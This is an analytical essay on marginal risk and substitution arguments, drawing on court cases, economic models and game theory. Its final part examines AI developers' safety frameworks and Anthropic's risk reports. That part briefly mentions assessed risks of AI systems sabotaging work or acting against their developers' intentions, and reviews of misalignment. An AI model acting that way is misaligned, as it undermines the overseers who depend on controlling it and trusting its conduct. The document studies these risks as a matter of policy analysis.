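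Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all n teams start with the same level of care. A team that cuts its care by a small amount x gains x/µ in its chance of winning. Beating a rival is worth e multiplied by the level of care, since that is the chance that there is a safe success to fight over. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by x. The gain and the loss balance when:

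care = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. If enmity is half as strong, two teams take full care, but five still run a 60% risk.

In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, so the third team adds no separate accident risk. The extra 17 points come entirely from every team taking less care. More knowledge can also raise the risk. If two teams with µ and e equal to 1 know both their own skill and each other's, the risk is 67% instead of 50%.

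Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the weaker teams cut corners, and in a larger group the winner is less likely to be weak. When skill matters much more than care (µ = 5) and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything and that taking less care always helps a team win. These assumptions fit a race for a decisive technology better than a market in which several companies can prosper. In the model, rivals have no reason to react if the newcomer takes another team's place, because the number of teams stays the same. Real rivals might react if the newcomer had more money than the team it replaced, or if they trusted it less.

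### Would another mine supply the coal?

Courts have tested the claim that s equals 1 in disputes over coal mines, where the argument is that if one mine does not supply the coal, another will. Coal damages the climate gradually, so it is not a close match for a laboratory accident, but the argument has the same form.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit considered four coal leases that would extend the lives of two Wyoming mines. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of American coal. Burning this coal in power stations would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land, had concluded that refusing the leases would not change national emissions because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. The court called this the "perfect substitution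 assumption".

The judges faulted the assumption because the bureau had no data to show that other mines could fill a gap of 230 million tons, or at what price. They also found that it contradicted basic economics, since the bureau itself had described the replacement coal as more expensive. A government forecast that the bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it. The forecast did not model the loss of these mines, so it gives no estimate of s, but it does show that coal use depends on price.

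The Tenth Circuit ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases. The law it applied allows an agency to choose the more harmful option if it gives honest and rational reasons. So the ruling required evidence for a claim about substitution, but did not settle how much substitution would justify a mine. Even if other mines replaced 90% of the coal, the leases would still add about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

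In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, Australia's NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) considered the proposed Rocky Hill mine, which would have produced coking coal, a material most steelmakers need. An economist called by the company argued that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, where standards might be lower. The economist argued that total emissions would then be the same or higher.

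The court rejected this for lack of evidence. It pointed out that replacement would depend on prices and that other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. If one refusal encourages others, s can fall below zero. With s at −0.2, the careful company in the earlier example would add 0.7 points, more than its isolated risk.

The court also found a "logical flaw" in the company's argument: an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause the same one. This moral objection could still apply to a company that had proved its claim about the market.

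The court accepted that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the likely demand for coking coal without Rocky Hill. This finding was a good answer to the fear that mining would move abroad, but it also weakens the court's factual case by suggesting that steelmakers might burn a similar amount of coal either way. The court did not need to settle that question, because it held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were reason enough to refuse it.

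Later litigation left the question open for Australia as a whole. In *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a challenge to a minister's reasoning about the climate effects of extending two coal mines. Living Wonders' *High Court application* (2024) reports that the High Court then declined to hear a further appeal because it considered neither case suitable for deciding how national environmental law defines an "impact".

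### How much of the oil comes back?

Economists have estimated the replacement rate for oil. *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) explains that a company usually wants a particular oil field or coal seam because it is cheap to exploit. If that source is unavailable, producers have to turn to more expensive ones, so the price rises and customers use less.

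Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the share of lost oil that other producers replace:

share replaced = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The producers' response is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the customers' response is the percentage by which they cut consumption. If the two responses are equally strong, other producers replace half the oil. They replace all of it only if customers ignore the price, or if producers can supply any amount without a price rise.

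Leaving a barrel of oil in the ground reduces emissions by the barrel's own emissions minus the share replaced times the replacement's emissions per barrel. This has the same form as the substitution formula. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life cycle. Leaving it in the ground avoids 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from a typical mix of fields, but only 280 if it comes from other oil sands.

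Prest and colleagues estimate that keeping a barrel of oil off the market generally avoids 40% to 50% of its emissions. They ran 1.53 million simulations with different assumptions, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. The exceptions occur mainly when a dirtier source replaces a relatively clean one. Similarly, a careful company's withdrawal can increase the danger if a careless company replaces it.

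An earlier study similarly found that each barrel of federal oil left undeveloped would cut world consumption by half a barrel, according to the Salt Lake Tribune (2018). The Stockholm Environment Institute, whose researchers worked on that study, also estimated that phasing out U.S. federal leases for coal, oil and gas would cut emissions by more than 100 million tons in 2030, even after other producers had replaced some of the fuel (*Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*).

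These estimates all come from models, because nobody can observe which wells pump more when another closes. Still, they make a replacement rate of 1 look implausible for oil. They are a poor guide to the rate for a dangerous experiment, which has no world price. Substitution may well be higher in research than in oil, because drivers can use less petrol when it becomes expensive, whereas a single laboratory can satisfy the whole world's demand for a discovery.

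### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even a well-supported estimate of s leaves a moral question. Suppose a chemist can take a job developing chemical weapons, and another chemist will do the same work if the first declines. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that few people take "someone else will do it" very seriously as an excuse, but that it is hard to challenge if only consequences matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, explains that he defended the consequentialist view that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference, including through its side effects.

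Glover thought that people often claim to make no difference when they do. One cause is what he called a "size illusion", in which people infer "this won't matter to anyone" from "this won't solve the problem". One of the mine extensions in the Australian case would account for 0.042% of the world's annual emissions, but that adds up to about 535 million tons over the life of the project.

Another of Glover's examples concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all lose their lunch, and each bandit has stolen as many beans as one lunch contains. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. A small addition to a catastrophic risk likewise makes a real difference, even if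 nobody can detect it. Full substitution is different, because another bandit would take the same beans if this one didn't join the raid.

The complicity reply to the consequentialist view is that people are responsible for what they do, even if someone else was willing to do the same. Bernard Williams made a related argument about integrity with the example of Jim, who can shoot one villager or stand by while a captain shoots that villager and nineteen others. If Jim shoots, he becomes a killer, and Williams thought that a theory concerned only with the number of deaths gives this too little weight.

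In *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, Rendall (2015) argues that rich countries owe the victims of climate change compensation for unjust enrichment, even if others would have produced the same emissions anyway. In that case, the rich countries might not make the victims worse off, but they still gain at the victims' expense. By the same reasoning, a company that profits from a dangerous project could owe something to the people it endangers, even if a rival would have endangered them equally.

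Acting on the complicity reply raises the total risk when the replacement would be worse. In the first row of the table, the careful company lowers the total risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is 32 million fewer expected deaths. A company that stayed out to avoid complicity would be putting its own innocence ahead of those lives. But this criticism holds only if a replacement is very likely, the company really is careful, and its rivals don't speed up in response. The company has an interest in believing all three.

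The consequentialist defence has a different problem, which is that each company's marginal risk can be zero even when the companies together create a risk. Suppose ten companies could each build the same project, which carries a 1% risk, and the market has room for only one. If the company that is building withdraws, another takes its place, so no single company's refusal would change the risk. If all ten refused, the risk would fall from 1% to zero.

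The excuse that someone else would build anyway works only when there is room for just one project. AI companies that use this excuse point to their rivals, but a rival that is already building is not a replacement.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why cases like that of the ten companies are awkward for consequentialists. They judge acts by their results, but seem unable to condemn any of the acts that together produce a bad one. Some people respond by asking "What if everyone did it?" Glover was not persuaded, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. It sounds disastrous if everyone builds, but much better if everyone builds only when they are safer than the company they would replace. That rule might cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, but it would never bring the risk to zero.

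A consequentialist can also ask what the ten companies could do together. The substitution rate is 1 for each company separately, but zero for all ten as a group if nobody else can build. Scientists have sometimes managed to refuse as a group. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where the participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

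An agreement of this kind is harder to reach among companies that compete for money, and a single defector could undo it. But a company can promise to stop if the other nine stop too. If its only reason for building is that someone else would, it has no reason not to make that promise.

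## Is one project's caution worth less when the others are reckless?

A company that goes ahead with its project can still choose how carefully it works. Suppose the project on its own has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the risks from other projects. Suppose also that the company can remove this risk completely, at some cost, and that nobody else changes what they do as a result.

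If the background risk is also 10%, the company's caution lowers the total risk from 19% to 10%, or nine percentage points. If the other projects are reckless and the background risk is 90%, the same caution lowers the total from 91% to 90%, or one point. The company would add the same amounts, p(1 − Q), by working carelessly.

The chance of survival, however, rises by the same proportion in both cases, one-ninth or about 11%. It goes from 81% to 90% in the safer field and from 9% to 10% in the reckless one. A project that removes its risk p multiplies the world's chance of survival by 1/(1 − p), whatever the others do.

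### Percentage points or proportions?

If caution has a fixed cost, the decision should be guided by how many percentage points it takes off the risk of catastrophe. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, a nine-point reduction saves 720 million lives in expectation, and a one-point reduction saves 80 million. A safety measure that costs the same in both fields therefore achieves nine times as much in the safer one. But 80 million lives is still an enormous number, so other people's recklessness is a poor reason to skip a cheap precaution.

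The proportional rise in the chance of survival is useful when nobody knows the background risk. A company choosing between two precautions can pick the one that raises that chance by the larger proportion, and this will be the right choice however dangerous its rivals are.

The proportion by which caution raises the chance of survival can even determine whether caution is worthwhile, if the company would pay for it only in futures where the world survives. Suppose caution means giving up a share of the profits from the next fifty years. With a 90% background risk, most of those profits will probably never arrive, so giving them up costs less in expectation. The expected benefit of caution shrinks by the same factor, so the background risk doesn't affect the decision. But the company pays safety engineers' wages now, whether or not the world survives, so background risk reduces the benefit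 of hiring them without reducing the cost.

The proportional fall in total risk is a poor measure of what the company's caution achieves here too. That caution cuts total risk by 47% in the safer field and 1.1% in the reckless one, a ratio of 43 to 1, but it saves only nine times as many expected lives in the safer field.

The background risk may also change. If it is equally likely to be 10% or 90% over the period, caution removes five percentage points of risk on average. A company undervalues its own caution if it assumes its rivals will stay reckless when governments may soon restrain them.

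### Each reduction makes the next worth more

Suppose two projects each have an isolated risk of 50%, so the world has a 25% chance of survival. Making one project safe raises that chance by 25 points, and then making the other safe raises it by another 50. Suppose also that the effort of making a project safe is justified only if it adds more than 30 points. Then neither project is worth fixing alone, but fixing both is worthwhile because it adds 75 points, more than the 60 needed to justify the effort for two projects.

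The next table shows how strong this effect is for ten independent projects that remove their risks one after another.

| Isolated risk of each project | Total risk from all ten | What the first project's caution removes | What the last project's caution removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.91 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 65% | 3.9 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 50 points |

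The returns increase steeply only when the projects are very dangerous or share a cause. In the earlier example of a shared technology with a 2% chance of being dangerous (and r at 50%), the first of ten projects to withdraw removes about 0.002 points of risk, and the last removes a full point. A regulator who considered the ten withdrawals one at a time might reject every one as pointless, even though together they would remove the whole 2% risk.

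None of this applies to repeatable disasters whose harms add up, because there each reduction is worth the same in any order.

### Do people see that protections multiply?

Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, and it can raise either the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. Raising the 4% to 9% is the right choice, even though it adds five points rather than 40. It makes the chance of surviving both dangers 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, while the alternative makes it 4% × 80%, or 3.2%.

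The example comes from *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), in which Elga, Zhu and Griffiths tested whether people understand this. They asked participants to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Each participant had $100 million to divide among three independent dangers, and the goal was to minimise the chance that any of them happened. For each danger, participants saw the probability of disaster and how far spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 such problems and gave each person six.

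The best strategy depends on the current chance of surviving each danger divided by how much a given sum would add to that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Once spending raises that ratio to the next lowest, the two dangers should share the remaining money, and so on.

In the first experiment, 783 American adults spread their money more evenly than this strategy requires and paid too little attention to how likely each danger was to kill everyone. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices, with one weight for how much spending would help and another for the current chance of survival. Participants gave the first about 80% of the weight that would best match the optimal choices, but gave the second only about a quarter.

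A second experiment tested two ways of helping people choose. One group of 797 people saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another group, of 492, also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which is almost the answer. Neither change improved the choices. The correlation between the average choices and the best ones fell from 0.74 in the first experiment to 0.52 in both new groups. The multipliers seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

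The correlations are better evidence than the researchers' finding that average allocations did not differ between the versions. Every participant's three shares add up to 100%, so that comparison was bound to find no difference.

The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to repeat the work with policymakers. The problems were also much grimmer than most real ones, because the researchers drew the chances of survival at random from between 1% and 99%. If humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving each danger, a percentage point gained against one is worth at most 11% more than a point gained against another, so ignoring the difference does little harm. For severe dangers, the researchers suggest that advisers present complete spending plans, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, so that nobody has to do the multiplication.

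### When disasters leave people poorer

The threat of other disasters can also make a precaution worth more. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied disasters that don't kill people but reduce their consumption, meaning everything they buy and use. In their main model, several kinds of disaster strike at random, each at its own average rate, and every strike permanently cuts consumption by a random fraction. Society can eliminate any kind of disaster by paying a permanent tax.

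They illustrate the result with a simpler case in which two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, and an extra pound is assumed to be worth four times as much to someone half as rich. If only one disaster threatened, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption, both now and at the future date, to avert it. If the second disaster were coming too, society would be willing to give up 40% to avert the first, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already going to be poor.

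Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster alone, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35%. Each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40 is more than 35. But once society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs. The best policy is therefore to avert exactly one of the two, even though they are identical.

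Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule by saying that benefits add and costs multiply. Each new tax falls on people already made poorer by earlier ones, so it hurts more than the last. They also show that a government can't choose which disasters to avert by starting with the worst and working down the list. In one of their examples, society should avert the two lesser disasters and leave the worst, even though it should choose the worst if it could avert only one.

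They applied the model to seven threats, using figures they call very rough. With the same aversion to poverty as in the simple case, society should avert five of the seven, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a stronger aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. With a weaker aversion, where an extra pound is worth only twice as much to someone half as rich, the interactions would cancel out and society could judge each disaster separately.

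A project's caution is worth less if the others might cause extinction first, and more if they might leave the world poor and fragile. The cost of caution matters too. Martin and Pindyck find diminishing returns for precautions that take a large share of a society's consumption, but one laboratory's safety budget is tiny by comparison. Paying for such a small precaution leaves nobody noticeably poorer, so it is no reason to skip the next one, unless there are a great many of them.

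### How long is the future that caution saves?

Later risks also reduce the value of a precaution, because they shorten the future it saves. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that prominent estimates of the value of preventing extinction leave out this effect and are therefore far too high.

One of the papers he criticises is *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of extinction from biological causes by a hundredth. They assumed that if humanity avoided extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years, or 10,000 centuries. In one of their three models, the programme saves a year of human life for $18 to $50.

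Thorstad adds a constant risk of extinction from all causes. If that risk is 20% per century, a civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. He also thinks people today can do little about the risks of the distant future, so he credits the programme with making only the present century safer. The table gives his figures for the cost of saving one year of life.

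| Risk of extinction from all causes | Programme lowers biological risk in every century | Programme lowers it in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% per century | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, well below every figure in the last column.

Thorstad argues that if the risk of extinction is high and will stay high, preventing one catastrophe gains little, because another is likely to follow. He calls this a "dialectical flip" because people who want society to spend more on preventing extinction often cite high risk as the reason. In his model, halving the total risk for one century is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 1%.

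Almost all of this penalty comes from later centuries. If other causes posed a 20% risk this century and none afterward, they would reduce the value of a precaution by only a fifth. So the argument depends heavily on assuming that the risk never falls, and most replies are objections to that assumption.

In a comment on the first post in the series on Reflective altruism, Joe Benton described a future with ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer age. Benton gave this picture only a one-in-twenty chance of being roughly right and still found that a tiny reduction in this century's risk was worth a huge number of lives. Dan Keys also objected to assuming a constant rate of risk and preferred to split the future into two stages. On that view, raising the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 1% also raises the chance of surviving the next billion years by 1%, however small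 that chance is.

As a rough calculation, suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and then vanishes. Preventing a catastrophe now would save about 6,400 of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10,000 centuries, instead of five. Someone who gave this future only a 1% chance, and otherwise accepted Thorstad's model, would expect to save about 69 centuries. The cost per year of life saved would fall from $35,000–$100,000 to about $2,600–$7,300. That is still far above $100, so a small chance of safety is not enough to bring this particular estimate down to that level. Doing so would take a chance of roughly 30% to 80%, or a much larger future population than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

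*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk might fall because some dangers are more like a single trial than a repeated one. If superintelligent AI is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, that danger is over, and a benign system might then remove others. A commenter on the reply added that critics such as Thorstad pay too little attention to the chance that their own model is wrong.

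Thorstad accepts that a lasting fall in risk would restore much of the value, but he wants an argument for expecting one. He replied to Keys that technology creates most of the danger and is advancing quickly. He also objected that assigning a probability to a hopeful model doesn't replace evidence that the model is true. His demand for evidence is fair, but it applies equally to the assumption of constant risk, which is also a forecast about distant centuries. The value of one project's caution in a reckless field depends on whether the others will still be reckless after the present danger has passed.

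### When one country's safety depends on its neighbour's

So far we have treated the other projects' behaviour as fixed. If they are also deciding how careful to be, each one's neglect can weaken the others' reasons to be careful. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) calls this problem interdependent security.

They imagine two small neighbouring countries with one nuclear reactor each. A meltdown in either would ruin both, and a second meltdown would do no further damage. Each reactor has a 10% chance of melting down unless its country installs safeguards, which remove the risk. Each country would lose 1,000 units of money in a meltdown and cares only about its own losses.

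If the neighbour has safeguards, a country gains 100 by installing its own, because it removes a 10% chance of losing 1,000. If the neighbour has none, the gain is only 90, because the neighbour's reactor might have ruined the country anyway. If safeguards cost 95, each country faces the following expected losses, including what it spends on safeguards.

| | Neighbour installs safeguards | Neighbour does not |
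|---|---|---|
| Country installs safeguards | 95 | 195 |
| Country does not | 100 | 190 |

Each country prefers to install safeguards if its neighbour installs them, and to go without if its neighbour goes without. Both outcomes are stable, even though mutual safety costs each country half as much as mutual neglect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone.

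In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. The same reactors can produce either game, depending on the price of safeguards:

- Below 90, each country installs safeguards whatever its neighbour does.
- Between 90 and 100, the countries are in a stag hunt.
- Between 100 and 190, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
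- Above 190, even mutual safety costs more than it saves.

A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a country that trusts its neighbour to install safeguards does best by installing them too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that trust only makes it safer to cheat, so the countries also need penalties or payments.

Heal and Kunreuther contrast the reactors with acid rain, where each country's pollution adds to the other's damage. Cleaning up one's own pollution is then worth 100 whatever the neighbour does, so no range of prices produces a stag hunt. The same is true of other repeatable disasters whose harms simply add up.

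In a fairly safe field, once-only catastrophes rarely produce a stag hunt either. If each reactor had a 1% risk, safeguards would be worth 9.9 to a country with a careless neighbour and 10 to one with a careful neighbour, so only prices between 9.9 and 10 would produce a stag hunt. Prices between 10 and 19.9 would still produce a prisoner's dilemma. More reactors widen both ranges. With ten countries and a 10% risk at each reactor, prices from about 39 to 100 produce a stag hunt and prices from 100 to about 650 produce a prisoner's dilemma.

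Competition is a more likely source of stag hunts. Suppose safeguards cost a company 8 if its rival also installs them, but 12 if the rival does not, because the rival then takes some of its customers. Even with risks of 1% and losses of 1,000, each company will install safeguards if its rival does, and otherwise will not.

Concern for other people solves much of the prisoner's dilemma. If each country cared about its neighbour's losses as much as its own, safeguards would be worth 180 to it with a careless neighbour and 200 with a careful one, so it would install them at any price below 180, whatever its neighbour did. But this concern would not solve every stag hunt. At a price of 185, two such countries would be right to install safeguards together, but neither would be right to install them if it expected the other to refuse.

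### How a few movers can tip the rest

Neglect can spread within a single organisation. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch. A careful division gains little from its caution if another division can bankrupt the whole bank. Similarly, if a virus can enter a computer network through any machine and infect all the others, the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Kunreuther and Heal (2012) note in *Managing Catastrophic Risk* that, without government intervention, it may be economically rational for people in this position not to protect themselves.

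Caution can spread in the same way. Suppose ten countries each have a reactor with a 10% risk, and safeguards cost 45. With nine careless neighbours, safeguards are worth only 39 to a country, so no country installs them. But if two countries install them anyway, safeguards become worth 48 to each of the other eight, which then all gain by installing them too.

Sometimes persuading one participant to take precautions is enough to make the others follow. Suppose three countries have reactors with a 10% risk and a fourth has a reactor with a 50% risk. Safeguards cost 60 in each of the first three countries and 400 in the fourth. If no country has safeguards, they are worth about 41 to each of the first three and 365 to the fourth, so none of them buys. A subsidy of 40 would persuade the fourth country to install them. Safeguards would then be worth at least 81 to each of the other three, so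 they would buy their own. With safeguards in all four countries, the total risk would fall from 64% to zero.

Heal and Kunreuther conclude that persuading a few key players may work as well as persuading everyone. This holds only when the rest are in a stag hunt. Safeguards are never worth more than 100 to any one of the ten countries, so if they cost each country 150, the last careless country would stay careless even if the other nine had paid for them.

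## How do AI companies use marginal risk, and is the reasoning sound?

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. Many developers compare how easy an attack would be with a new model and in a world without such a model, and add safeguards if the model would make the attack much easier.

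Some developers also compare their models with their rivals'. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the developer may weaken its own safeguards on the grounds that the danger exists anyway. This reasoning makes the developer's model look less harmful because a rival was reckless, even though the model gives an attacker as much help as before.

Williams and colleagues think measuring how much a model increases risk is generally sensible, but they find the comparison with rivals unusual. They say it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

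### What the frameworks allowed in 2025

At least six of the thirteen organisations referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication. The table summarises their frameworks as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | How rivals' models could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
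| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
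| Amazon | It considered how much a model helps beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and set the most detailed conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it had to confirm rigorously that a rival had such a model without comparable safeguards. It could lower them only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim.

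Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still argued that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation applies them. That argument is reasonable for theft, because a thief can target the least secure company.

Meta's test gives an odd result if taken literally. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and either one would be enough for an attack. Removing either model alone would not prevent the attack, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

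### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic has gradually given its rivals' behaviour a larger role in its policy. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to cases where any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version.

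Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on many developers and none can secure it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

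Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. That description leaves out an exception Anthropic added in 2024. The new policy openly separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

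By "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic means an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and uses such an argument to justify going ahead, its next Risk Report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
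- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also explicitly approve the report. This extra approval makes the argument harder to use casually. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether the analysis played a "major" role, and the policy gives no number for either.

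In the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

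Neither promise applies when one careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its promises do not cover. If every company made the promise to match careful competitors, companies that were all careful already would have a reason to stay careful. But if they were all careless, the promise would not require any of them to become careful first. The stag hunt between two countries with reactors has the same problem.

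### What the Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under the new policy. The first, February's *Risk Report* (2026), uses "marginal risk" for the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It uses "absolute risk" for the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The policy instead uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.

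A low absolute rating in a Risk Report does not show that the total risk is low, because the rating is for an imaginary industry in which every developer works as Anthropic does, and the real industry may be much more dangerous. Suppose there are five developers, and each would carry an independent risk of 0.1% if it worked as Anthropic does. The absolute risk, by the report's definition, is about 0.5%. If the other four actually carry a risk of 1% each, the true total is about 4%.

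In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI systems and from attacks with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. Given these ratings, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report considers both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons as low, and again concluded that its work passes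 a cost-benefit test. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post published the day after the report, Anthropic was noticeably less confident about automated research than before.

A company that rates its absolute risk as low does not need to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. Mowshowitz's account mentions no special approval by the Board and the trust, and the ratings gave Anthropic no obvious reason to seek it. The approval rule therefore seems untested.

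Outside reviewers have partly supported the ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive private data on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy counts a model as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so the company's promises about competitors may matter sooner than its own assessment suggests.

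METR's review of the section on misaligned AI was much lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

Ratings in words are also hard to combine across an industry. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Suppose ten companies each carry an independent risk that they call low. If "low" means 0.1%, the total risk is about 1%, but if it means 2%, the total is 18%.

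### Can a company judge its rivals' safeguards?

To compare itself with a rival, a company has to know what the rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish either. Developers may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep their safeguards secret. A company may also overrate its own precautions and underrate its rivals'.

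Companies struggle to answer these questions even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without determining whether the model needed them. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological misuse had been missing from some of its traffic for almost a year. Mowshowitz reports that the gap affected 133 million exchanges and about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors. A company that can overlook such a gap in its own system is unlikely to measure a rival's safeguards accurately from outside.

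In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

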